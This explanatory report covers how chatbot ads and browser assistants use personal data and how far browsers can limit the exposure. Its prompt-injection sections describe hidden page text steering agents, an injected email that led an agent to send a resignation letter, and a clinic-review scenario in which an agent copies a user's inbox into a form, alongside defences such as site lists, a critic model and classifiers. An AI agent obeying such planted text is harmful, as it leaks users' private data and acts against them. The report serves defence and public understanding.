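# Privacy risks from generative AI in ad targeting and browser assistants, and whether browsers can contain them

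## How online ads and browser assistants use personal data

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. This report mainly concerns large language models, which are trained on text to read and write language. Companies use these models in advertising and in browser assistants, and both uses involve web users' personal data. In advertising, what people type to a chatbot can help decide which ads they see. A browser assistant is an AI feature in a web browser that can read the pages a person visits and, in some versions, click and type on them. Both uses can expose personal data to advertisers, the companies that run the assistants, and attackers. People disagree about how much of this exposure the browser can prevent.

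### Choosing an ad

When a news site loads with an empty ad space, the browser sends a request to an ad company. The request usually includes the page's address, the type of device, a rough location and, if the browser permits it, an identifier that distinguishes it from other browsers. The ad company runs an auction among advertisers in a fraction of a second, and the browser downloads the winner's ad. Search engines and social networks run similar auctions on their own systems, using their own records of the user. A chatbot that carries ads, as ChatGPT now does, adds the conversation to the data available for targeting them.

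A contextual ad depends only on what is on the page or in the chat at that moment. Someone reading about hay fever sees an ad for antihistamines, and so would anyone else on that page. A personalised ad depends partly on past chats, past behaviour or a profile, which is a stored set of facts and guesses about one person, such as age, income and interests. The hay fever reader might see an ad for air purifiers on a football site a week later.

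In customer-list targeting, an advertiser such as a pharmacy uploads its customers' email addresses or phone numbers. The ad platform matches them against its own users and shows the ads to the people on both lists. Advertisers normally scramble the addresses with a one-way function called a hash before uploading them. This hides the addresses from a stranger who intercepts the file, but the platform can hash the addresses it already holds and see which ones match.

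It also matters who collected the data. A shop's record of what people did on its own site is "first-party" data. A third-party tracker is another company's code that the shop has placed on its pages, and it reports each visit to that company. A shop can learn little about a person from its own log, but a company whose tracker sits on thousands of sites and recognises the same browser on each can assemble something close to a reading history. The same company can be either a first or a third party. Google is the first party when someone uses its search engine, and a third party when someone visits a clinic's site that has Google Analytics installed.

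### What the assistants can read

Browser assistants can be extensions, panels built into the browser, agents that act for the user, or a combination of these.

A browser extension is an add-on program that the user installs. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI extensions work. A background script runs while the extension is active. It can place another script in every page the user opens, which reads the page and sends what it finds back to the background script. Most AI extensions are built on someone else's model, and nine of the ten examined in the paper generated their answers on a server. The operator is the company that runs the assistant and those servers.

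According to *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's guide to the add-on that lets its Codex agent work in Chrome, users may have to let the add-on "read and change all your data on all websites" and read their browsing history from every signed-in device when they install it. Codex then asks for permission before it uses each new website and each time it accesses browsing history. OpenAI imposes these narrower limits itself, after Chrome has already granted the add-on the broader access.

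The built-in side panel is part of the browser, so users don't have to install it. In Chrome, the user opts in once. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* explains that opening the panel then shares the current tab with the Gemini assistant by default. On a computer, the user can also share up to ten other open tabs. If a shared tab holds a Google document, Gemini may fetch the entire document from the user's account, including the parts not on the screen.

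A browser agent also acts by clicking, filling in forms and moving between sites. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google's version, auto browse, can use every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in. It chooses which sites to visit and may give them personal information to complete the task. With permission, it can also sign in through Chrome's password manager without seeing the password.

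Where the agent runs also affects what personal data is exposed. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* distinguishes a browser inside the app, which has its own separate logins, from the Chrome extension, which uses the person's existing logins, and from a cloud browser, which runs remotely and can continue in the background. Google also has a remote browser, and its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the data it handles there, including the cookies that keep a person signed in to websites. The operator of a remote browser therefore holds the cookies that give access to those accounts as well as the text of the pages.

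### What is on offer in December 2026

OpenAI launched a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025 and later set 9 August 2026 as its last day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* now covers only leftover data. The browser's functions remain available in the desktop app and the Chrome extension. Both have a Side Chat, which Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* describes as a way to ask about the open page without copying or pasting.

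In early December, Google extended Chrome's auto browse feature to subscribers to its cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). Until then, only the two more expensive plans had included it.

Perplexity, an AI search company, still has its Comet browser, but Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) described it in July as losing momentum. The article also described Dia, another AI browser, as retreating to business customers. In September, Perplexity put Comet's ability to control pages behind paid credits, which angered people who were already paying, according to Cubbins's *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (2026). On 30 November, Chen's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (2026)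 reported a class action against the company. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026), the plaintiffs make the still unproven allegation that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page visited, even when the history setting is off and the assistant has not been opened.

Separate AI browsers have had a poor year. Assistants inside the browsers people already use have done better, and those browsers hold users' email and bank logins.

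### From the page to the model, and into memory

A model can process a web page only when the assistant adds the page's text to its context, the single run of text the model receives for each reply. The context also contains the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest request. Dejan's *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*, a post on a search-marketing firm's blog, describes how Chrome prepares the page text. According to the post, Chrome takes the page as displayed, including logged-in content such as an account balance, blanks out password fields, removes ads and material embedded from other websites, and sends the rest as an outline. According to Google's privacy notice, some of the page content Gemini uses might not be visible to the user.

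The model does not retain the context after it replies, but the operator stores some of the data under rules that vary by company and type of data. OpenAI says it keeps no separate complete record of what its Chrome extension does, but it keeps anything that entered the context, such as page text, screenshots and summaries. Google keeps chats in the user's account for 18 months by default. Human reviewers see a subset of these chats, and Google keeps the reviewed chats, detached from the account, for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. If the user turns off the "Keep activity" setting, Google holds new chats for 72 hours. Google says it logs the text of pages read through Chrome "temporarily", but its statement gives no number of days.

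Memory, in the narrower sense, is what an assistant stores from earlier sessions and uses in later ones. It is usually a summary. Atlas, for instance, kept what OpenAI called facts and insights from browsing, but not the full pages. A summary can reveal more than the page it came from, because it can turn an article about egg freezing into a conclusion about the reader, such as "is looking into egg freezing". It can also remain after its source is deleted. OpenAI warns former Atlas users that deleting their ChatGPT chats does not delete the browser memories.

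### The same-origin policy and prompt injection

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading another website's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port, so a clinic's site and a webmail site have different origins, and code on the clinic's page cannot read the mailbox open in the next tab. The policy has never done much to stop tracking, because site owners add trackers' code to their pages and the browser then treats it as the site's own. It also doesn't restrict a browser assistant the way it restricts a website, so an assistant with access to both the clinic and webmail tabs can read both.

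Prompt injection is text placed in a page or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. It works because the user's request and the page text enter the model's context as the same kind of input. Developers train models to obey the user and ignore instructions found in web pages, but a cleverly worded page can sometimes overcome that training. The text can be invisible to a human reader, such as white letters on a white background. Google lists several possible results, including an agent that posts private information from someone's email on a public website and one that forwards their Gmail messages to an outside service.

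### Three flows of data

Personal data can leave by three routes, and "containing" the risk means something different on each.

Advertisers get data from trackers, customer lists, and whatever an ad platform reveals when it serves an ad or reports a click. Containment here would mean that a person can see an ad without revealing to the advertiser or a tracker what they read or wrote. A browser can help by blocking trackers, withholding identifiers, and sending every site an opt-out signal, a setting that indicates the user refuses the sale or sharing of personal data. It cannot detect an AI company matching chats to ads on its own servers.

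The assistant sends data to its operator whenever it performs a task. Containment would mean that it sends only the pages the user intended to share, and that the operator keeps them no longer than the task requires. The strictest form is an on-device model, which runs on the user's own computer or phone and need not send the page anywhere. A browser can control what data leaves the device, but what happens to it afterwards depends on the operator's promises and the law.

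Attackers get data when injected text or a security flaw causes the assistant to disclose it. Since new attacks may always be able to manipulate the model, containment has to limit what a manipulated assistant can do, for instance by restricting which sites it can read during a task or by making it stop for the user's approval.

### One visit to a clinic

Suppose a woman is signed in to her webmail in one Chrome tab and has a fertility clinic's page about egg freezing open in another. She opens the Gemini panel, asks for a summary of the clinic's page, and then asks auto browse to book a first appointment.

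Ad tracking may have begun before she used the assistant. If the clinic's page has a third-party tracker, the tracker's company already knows that this browser visited it. The summary need not add to this data, since Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and that it will tell users if this changes. An operator that does sell ads alongside chats would have to decide whether to use her question to target them. The booking can add more data, because any other clinic sites that the agent opens in her browser along the way may also have trackers, which would log visits she never chose to make. The clinic she books with also now has her email address, which it could later upload to an ad platform as part of a customer list.

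When the panel opens, the text and address of the clinic's page go to the operator, Google. Her webmail isn't included unless she shares that tab or has connected her mail to Gemini. Google saves her question and the answer to her activity if that setting is on. If she also has memory on, then in later, unrelated chats Gemini may draw on what she said about egg freezing. Google's notice allows for this use of sensitive information. Almost all of this is how the service is designed to work, and she may be happy with it.

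Suppose the clinic prints patient reviews on its page, and one contains hidden instructions to open the user's email, copy the latest messages and paste them into the comment form. If Chrome strips out material embedded from other websites, as Dejan describes, the model would never receive a review from a box supplied by an outside company, but it would still receive one that the clinic's own server wrote into the page. While the user is only asking for a summary, the worst likely result is a misleading summary. Once the agent is booking an appointment, it can open the user's mailbox because it has the user's access. Copying the messages into the form wouldn't break the same-origin policy, because the agent would do it and the clinic's page would never read the mailbox.

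Google says on its help page that its agent keeps to sites relevant to the task and aims to ask before it submits a form, schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive health data. Google also warns that these safeguards do not guarantee protection and that the most important safeguard is the user's own monitoring. Researchers have since tested how well such safeguards withstand deliberate attacks.

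There are three broad views on how to limit these privacy risks. AI companies that sell advertising say they can match ads to people inside their own systems, so advertisers never see a conversation. Others would rely on the browser, which sits between the user, the websites and the assistant, and can therefore block trackers, limit what an agent may read and make it ask permission first. Sceptics say the browser is the wrong safeguard to rely on, because the assistant needs the access that the browser would have to refuse, and because much of the harm happens on servers that no browser can inspect.

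## The case that ads can be personalised without exposing conversations

AI companies begin their argument with the cost of free service. OpenAI published *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) on 9 February, when the first ads appeared in the United States. The company said that its Free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, need expensive computing that ads can help pay for. It promised that advertisers would never see anyone's chats, memories or personal details, only totals such as views and clicks. It also promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that users could control the personalisation.

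In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) cites this remark alongside internal projections of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. OpenAI's ad business has since grown quickly, to $1 billion a year based on its pace at the end of August, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Its goal is $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

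The privacy argument is that OpenAI matches ads to ChatGPT conversations on its own servers. Advertisers give OpenAI their ads and bids in advance, along with a description of the customers they want, and OpenAI compares these with the conversation. An advertiser can reach someone planning a kitchen renovation without learning who that person is or what they wrote. Ads on an ordinary news site, by contrast, depend on data that the browser sends to an ad company. If OpenAI keeps to its design, advertisers learn less from an ad that nobody clicks than they often do on the open web.

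OpenAI still uses the conversation, and critics object to that use. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, summed up the company's pledges as a promise not to sell people's data "but we will lease it in aggregate and target you personally". Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) raises a similar worry, that what matters now is whether prompts shape a system's understanding of a person and what else the company can do with that understanding. So there are two claims to test: that advertisers don't see conversations, and that users can limit what OpenAI does with them.

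### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Suppose someone on the Free plan asks which tent would suit a family of four in a wet climate. ChatGPT writes its answer, and a separate system looks for an ad.

That system first works out what the person wants. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which it uses to find ads that might fit. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A language model with extra training for the job also interprets the chat and nominates ads. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), the model considers several turns of the conversation, so it can still treat "something cheaper" as a question about tents if the person mentioned them earlier.

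The system compares this reading of the chat with what advertisers have supplied. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for users, lists the ad's title, text and landing page, the advertiser's "context hints" and its targeting choices. A context hint is a plain description of suitable conversations, such as "people planning a camping holiday", and it guides the match but isn't a strict rule. The targeting choices can include a city or postcode and the type of device, according to OpenAI's guidance for advertisers, *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*.

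If several ads qualify, the system ranks them by both relevance and the advertisers' bids. Advertisers can pay per thousand views or per click, or ask OpenAI to target people likely to buy something. Some now bid through Magnite and PubMatic, two outside companies whose software places ads across the web, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. The argument that matching ads inside OpenAI avoids exposing conversations holds for these bids only if the two companies receive no details of the conversation.

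So far the tent ad is contextual, since it depends on the current chat and basic facts such as general location and language. If the person has personalisation on, OpenAI can also use past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads. A conversation last month about a tight budget might then make an ad from a discount shop more likely.

The winning ad appears below the answer with a label. Since October, OpenAI has also tested ads with several pictures that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. The model that writes the answer has no access to the ad unless the user shares it. This separation is meant to protect the answer from advertisers, but it does not prevent the conversation from reaching the ad system. Companies could also one day put ads in the answers themselves.

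### Why the system has to read a health chat

OpenAI says ads are not eligible to appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. To follow that rule, its software must first detect when a chat is about one of them. If someone types "I haven't slept since the miscarriage", a program has to infer from the sentence that the topic is health and then block the ad.

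This doesn't necessarily expose much more than using ChatGPT already does, because OpenAI's servers must process the sentence to answer it. The added risk depends on whether the result is kept. A filter could block the ad and immediately discard the label "health". If it stored the label, a filter meant to protect the user would give OpenAI a new sensitive fact about them.

The filter will also make mistakes. If people had 100 million health chats a day and the filter missed one in a thousand, ads would appear beside 100,000 of them daily. Those figures are invented, but ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even a very accurate filter could fail for many people.

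OpenAI's promise covers where ads appear, but it is less clear whether a health chat can influence an ad in a later chat about something else. On its help page, OpenAI answers the question of which user signals it does not use for ads by listing only information that advertisers never receive. Elsewhere on the page, it says that it may use memories and recent chats to select an ad, and it states no exception there for health. Someone who asks about egg freezing on Monday and sees no ad that day therefore can't tell whether the question affected an ad shown beside their holiday plans on Thursday.

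The rule has also become narrower. In February OpenAI excluded ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The help page now refers to "personal health", which might allow an ad beside a general question about vitamins. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had started to accept some health and finance advertisers and had changed its rules four times since March. OpenAI still refuses political ads.

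Keeping ads away from children involves a similar trade-off. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts that it believes belong to people under 18. Because anyone can enter a false birth date, it also predicts age from how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the general topics they discuss. It therefore guesses every account holder's age to protect some of them. The February test covered only logged-in adults, but OpenAI now also refers to ads in logged-out sessions, where it has no account history. It says those ads are suitable for all audiences.

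### What users can turn off

Free and Go users have an "Ads controls" page. If they turn off personalisation, OpenAI stops using other chats, ad history and stored topics to choose ads, but still uses the current chat. A second switch lets them block only past chats and memory, while still letting OpenAI learn from the ads they click or hide.

Users can also see the ads they have viewed and the topics OpenAI used to choose them. If they delete this data, OpenAI stops using it immediately and removes it from its servers within 30 days. This does not delete the chats, and OpenAI describes nothing that would stop the system from drawing the same conclusions from them again if the switch for past chats stays on.

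Avoiding ads altogether requires either paying or accepting a more limited service. Plus, Pro, business and education accounts have no ads. A person on the Free plan can remove ads without paying, but gets fewer messages and loses some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers pay but still see ads, and would have to move to another plan to avoid them. Temporary Chats show no ads on any plan and do not use or update memory.

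These are real controls, and the free option without ads is more than most websites offer. OpenAI also reported in March, without giving figures, that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them. People might leave the ads up because they like them or because they ignore them, so the low number of dismissals is little evidence of whether users know what the ads are based on.

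### Different rules in different countries

OpenAI introduced ads country by country, so statements from different months can seem to conflict. The dates below come from its own announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Places | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | United States | First ads, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans |
| 26 March | Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Pilots to begin in the coming weeks |
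| 11 August | United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan, South Korea | Ads have launched |
| 31 August | India, Europe, the Middle East, North Africa | Businesses can buy ads directly through Ads Manager |

By late October the programme reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes.

OpenAI opened direct ad buying in Europe in August, but its user help page says personalised ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland. These statements can both be true, because businesses can buy contextual ads, which are chosen based on the current chat. A user in Berlin might see an ad for tents while asking about tents, but OpenAI should not choose that ad based on last month's chats. The United Kingdom is outside the European Economic Area, so this exception does not cover British users.

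### Customer lists

ChatGPT also offers customer-list targeting. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that observers first spotted the feature in OpenAI's ad-buying tool in mid-May. It drew wider attention in October, when Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, described buying two ads in ChatGPT for the news site 404 Media.

Both ads told users that ChatGPT wasn't private and linked to an article about contractors who read people's chats. Cox used a context hint to aim them at people discussing privacy or current technology. The ad tool also let advertisers upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which identify phones. Cox found that an advertiser could be a large business or "essentially a random person".

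The purchase did not test the matching on real people. Cox (2026) explained in a newsletter the same day, *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, that the test ad used nobody's personal data. The feature almost certainly exists, however, since OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* gives advertisers instructions for it. They can show a campaign only to people on a list, hide it from them, or adjust their bid for those people to between a tenth of the usual amount and ten times it.

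OpenAI told 404 Media that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear, and that it deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said advertisers cannot see which individuals matched. When Cox asked whether OpenAI hashes the raw addresses that advertisers upload, as Meta does, OpenAI didn't answer directly.

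The main safeguard is that an advertiser can aim ads at a list only if it matches at least 25,000 ChatGPT users. Cox described the minimum as 25,000 entries, but OpenAI's instructions refer to matched users. That is stricter, because a file of 40,000 addresses would fail if only 20,000 belonged to ChatGPT accounts. In July the minimum applied to every list, but OpenAI later dropped it for lists used only to hide ads from the people on them, as PPC Land reported.

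The minimum stops someone from uploading one former partner's email address and sending that person an ad. It also applies after exclusions, so an advertiser can't single out one person by uploading a large list and excluding everyone else on it. OpenAI's instructions set no minimum for the group left after a location filter, so an advertiser might be able to upload a list of 25,000 people spread across a country and limit the campaign to a single postcode where perhaps three of them live. Cox did not test this, and OpenAI may well check for it, having promised in February to build guardrails against narrow targeting.

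Even a large list gives OpenAI new information. If a pharmacy uploads its customer list, OpenAI can tell which of its users shop there. OpenAI deletes the file, but the matched audience remains available for later campaigns. OpenAI's terms require advertisers to use their own customer data and forbid data from brokers, according to the marketing company Digital Applied (2026). The people on the list have no easy way to check whether an advertiser has followed these terms.

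Users would not learn about any of this from OpenAI's list of ad signals. On the help page, OpenAI says it shows ads using "information that stays within ChatGPT" and lists the current chat, general location and language, reactions to ads, past chats and memory. An uploaded phone number is not on the list and comes from outside ChatGPT. Another answer on the page mentions advertisers' "targeting selections", but few readers would guess that this could include their phone number.

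It is also unclear whether turning off personalisation stops list matching. OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid customer lists in the European Economic Area and Switzerland while personalisation is unavailable there, which suggests that it treats list matching as personalisation. If so, turning off personalisation might block list matching elsewhere too. But the user help page mentions only other chats, ad history and topics.

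### What a click reveals

OpenAI's promise to give advertisers only totals applies to the reports it sends them. When a user clicks an ad, the advertiser's website receives their IP address, as any website does, and any cookies the browser allows.

A debt adviser could write the hint "people who cannot pay their credit card bills" and give that campaign its own web address. Anyone who arrives there has probably just discussed debt with ChatGPT, and if they fill in a contact form, the adviser can attach that guess to a name. The guess might be wrong, since hints are not strict rules. Search ads have always leaked information in much the same way, but people tell chatbots more than they type into a search box, so a guess based on a chat can be more revealing.

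Data also travels back to OpenAI. Buchodi's *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system* examined traffic from the phones of consenting users. It found that each ad carries four encrypted tokens and that OpenAI's code on shops' websites reports which products visitors view. The tokens allow OpenAI to connect an ad in a chat with what someone later does on the shop's website. OpenAI is therefore a third-party tracker on those sites, though it is the first party inside ChatGPT.

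A browser that blocks trackers may stop this code. It has less control over OpenAI's other measurement tool, the Conversions API, because such tools normally send data directly from the shop's server to the ad platform. OpenAI calls both tools "important foundations" of its ad business.

A newer ad format lets advertisers see some messages directly. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that a business sponsors and a user can open from an ad. OpenAI's general rule is that an advertiser sees the messages a user sends to it and nothing else from ChatGPT. That rule is reasonable if users notice when they are messaging an advertiser instead of ChatGPT.

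OpenAI uses the same sort of identifiers to advertise itself. On 30 April it told American users by email that it would use cookies to promote its products on other websites. The setting was on by default for free accounts, according to *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*. On a help page about this marketing, OpenAI says it shares cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers with social networks and large ad platforms, but not conversations or uploaded files. Those companies can still learn that a particular person uses ChatGPT. A browser can block the cookie, but it can't stop OpenAI from sending a hashed email address from its own servers.

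### Who gets the ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa tested the system from the user's side in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published on 5 August 2026. They ran a sock puppet audit, creating fake accounts that differed in chosen ways and recording the ads each one received. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team used neighbourhood characteristics to design 91 accounts representing different income and racial groups. With 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

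That is fewer than three ads for every hundred conversations. Ads are much more common when people ask about things to buy. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) puts the figure at about 26% for commercial queries in ChatGPT.

The accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to about 18% over $10,000 and more than 60% over $50,000. The researchers found no statistically significant link with race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

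The researchers could not tell why income mattered, and they do not claim that OpenAI targets poorer people on purpose. Advertisers may have chosen certain areas, OpenAI's system may have predicted more clicks from them, or the simulated conversations may have differed. OpenAI says it uses general location as a signal, so the pattern could arise without any system recording a person's income.

Part of the audit supports OpenAI. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, and most promoted a company rather than a specific product. Retail and information companies together placed about 57% of the ads. But an audit like this can only record which ads arrive, so it cannot show what OpenAI stores about a user or confirm that advertisers never see a chat. The audit also covers an early stage of a fast-growing system. MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just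 14 Days* (2026) reported 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 60,000 two weeks earlier.

### Meta, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Meta uses AI chats to help choose ads outside the chatbot. In October 2025 it announced that, from 16 December, it would use what people typed or said to its Meta AI assistant to help select the posts and ads they saw on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might later see an ad for boots in their feed. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects, so it too has to identify those conversations first. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, people could avoid the assistant, but Meta offered no setting to keep AI chats out of ad selection. ChatGPT users who can turn off personalisation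 have more control.

Google shows ads in some of its AI products but not in others. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), it introduced ads in AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. AI Mode, its conversational version of search, shows ads on about 29% of commercial queries, by KampaignLab's figures. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said in January it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. The same question about tents can bring up an ad in AI Mode but not in Gemini, so users have to know which of two similar-looking Google assistants they are talking to.

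Microsoft has shown ads in its Copilot assistant since 2023, when it was called Bing Chat. People can turn off personalised ads in their Microsoft account, but they will still see other ads, as in ChatGPT.

In February 2026, days before ChatGPT's first ads appeared, Anthropic promised to keep its Claude assistant free of ads and sponsored links, and to prevent advertisers from influencing Claude's answers. It earns its money from subscriptions and business customers instead. Without ads, the company has no need to sort a health chat into an ad category or match a user against a pharmacy's customer list. It still receives and processes the conversation, and it has not ruled out revisiting the policy, though it said it would explain its reasons if it did.

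## The case that the browser can contain the risks

OpenAI's advertising promises concern its own servers, so users have to take them largely on trust. Browser makers can build limits into software that runs on the user's device. Every page a person opens passes through the browser, and so does every click an agent makes there. A rule in the browser can protect someone on a small clinic's site as well as on a bank's, even if the clinic knows nothing about prompt injection.

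Browsers already enforce rules like this. Besides the same-origin policy, Chrome has Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes so that a flaw in one is less likely to expose another. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's Chrome security team planned to extend this separation to agents.

The case for containing the risks in the browser is strongest if one accepts that models will sometimes be fooled by hostile text. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and described an attack that its own testing had found. The attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation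 letter instead. If training can't rule this out, some of the limits have to sit outside the model. A browser that blocks access to the user's mailbox during a task will do so even if a web page has fooled the agent.

Google calls such fixed checks "deterministic" and combines them with "probabilistic" ones, in which another model makes a judgement. A fixed rule may be too strict or too loose, but no text can override it, however cleverly worded. A model can judge situations that no rule covers, but it can get them wrong.

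Many people can now use these agents. 9to5Google (2026) reported in January that auto browse clicks and types on the user's device while a model on Google's servers directs it. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reports that Google brought the feature to paying Android users in the United States in August. On 15 October, OpenAI gave its Chrome extension, which has about 7 million users, more control over open tabs. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, reports that the extension can only read tabs in Chat mode but can operate them in Work mode. OpenAI suggests, for example, asking it to fill out a form for a new dentist and add the appointment to the user's calendars, a task very similar to the clinic booking described earlier.

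### Keeping the agent to the sites it needs

An agent that can use every site can carry data between sites that the browser would otherwise keep apart. To limit this, Google's Chrome draws up two lists of sites for each task, called Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read sites on one list, and may both read and act on sites on the other. If the agent tries to visit a site on neither list, a separate check determines whether the site is relevant to the task. Web pages can't influence this check directly, because it never receives their text.

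The lists can also reduce what Google receives. Under the full design, Chrome doesn't send the model any text from sites that aren't on the lists, including other companies' material embedded in an allowed page. The patient would see a banner ad on the clinic's page, but the agent wouldn't read it.

Chrome also has to guard against leaks through the web addresses an agent opens, which can carry data even if the agent types nothing into a page. The agent could open an address on an attacker's site that ends in "?note=egg-freezing", and the attacker would find those words in the site's log. Parker says a fixed check lets the model write only known, public addresses.

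This approach works best when the task makes the relevant sites obvious. "Book an appointment at this clinic" needs one or two sites, but "Find me a cheaper clinic" could need dozens that nobody can name in advance. A strict check would keep interrupting that search, while a loose one would give attackers more room. Google expected to need several attempts to get this right, and its first release tracked only the list of sites where the agent may act. Google promises users that the agent keeps to relevant sites, but that promise doesn't make clear whether Chrome yet enforces the separate list of sites the agent may only read.

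Even the full design restricts which sites can receive data more than it restricts what data they can receive. The agent can copy text from any site it can read to any site where it can type. If a task needs both the mailbox and the clinic's site, the lists allow the agent to copy an email into the clinic's form.

Other companies leave more of the choice to the user. In the older version of the side panel in Anthropic's Chrome extension, Claude proposes a plan that lists the sites it will use and must ask before using any others, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. OpenAI's extension asks about each new site and lets users keep lists of sites it may always or never use. Users can probably choose the sites a task needs better than a model can, but they have to stop to answer these requests.

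### A second model that never reads the page

The model that plans an agent's actions has to read web pages, so a hostile page can influence it. Google adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives only a description of each proposed action and compares it with what the user asked for. If the action doesn't match the request, the critic blocks it and sends feedback to the planning model, which tries another approach. After repeated failures, the agent can hand the task back to the user.

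This also helps when there is no attacker. If an agent misunderstands "move my appointment" and starts to cancel it, the critic may catch the mismatch with the user's request.

The privacy-focused browser company Brave has a similar "alignment checker", which receives Brave's rules, the user's request and the agent's response, but no raw page text. Brave acknowledges that a page can still get around the checker by manipulating the agent into writing a response that manipulates it.

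Giving the critic less to read makes it harder to manipulate but also gives it less information to judge by. Suppose the clinic agent proposes to type into a comment box. That is harmless if the text is a question about parking, but not if it is the contents of someone's inbox. Parker says the critic receives "metadata" but does not specify whether that includes the text to be typed. If it does, an attacker has a way to reach the critic. Otherwise, the critic could miss the theft.

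The extra checking also takes computing power. Anthropic's extension has a mode in which Claude reviews each action for safety, and the company warns that this mode uses up a customer's usage allowance faster than the others.

### Filters for hostile text

A classifier checks for prompt injection on every page that Chrome's agent views. It runs at the same time as the planning model, which saves time, and stops the agent from acting on text that the classifier identifies as a deliberate attempt to manipulate the agent. This may be the least troublesome safeguard for users, since most will never notice it. It could still block a harmless page, such as an article that quotes examples of prompt injection.

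Attackers can keep rewording their attacks to try to get past the filter, so Google uses language models to generate new attacks on its own agent. It focuses particularly on user posts and ads, because both can carry an attack to many people. It also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

OpenAI does something similar to harden the agent's model itself. It trained another model to attack the Atlas agent by trial and error. The attacking model proposed hostile text, received a record of how a simulated agent responded, and revised the text before trying again. It found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed, and OpenAI trained a more resistant agent on the successful ones.

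Browser makers have an advantage because Chrome updates itself, so a fix can reach users quickly. But a filter that improves after each new attack still leaves some people exposed to that attack before it improves. Parker describes the classifier as one layer among several and concedes that it can't flag everything.

### Asking the user first

Chrome asks for confirmation before its agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those with banking or personal medical information, which it identifies from a fixed list. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential steps, since software first has to recognise that a step is consequential. The list is more predictable, but it can be incomplete and might omit a small fertility clinic.

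OpenAI's cloud browser separates permission to use a site from approval of what the agent does there. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT should still ask before confirming a booking on a clinic's site that the user has allowed. Anthropic goes further with some actions and bars Claude from buying things, creating accounts or permanently deleting emails, even if the user approves. That rule also prevents Claude from buying train tickets for a user who wants it to.

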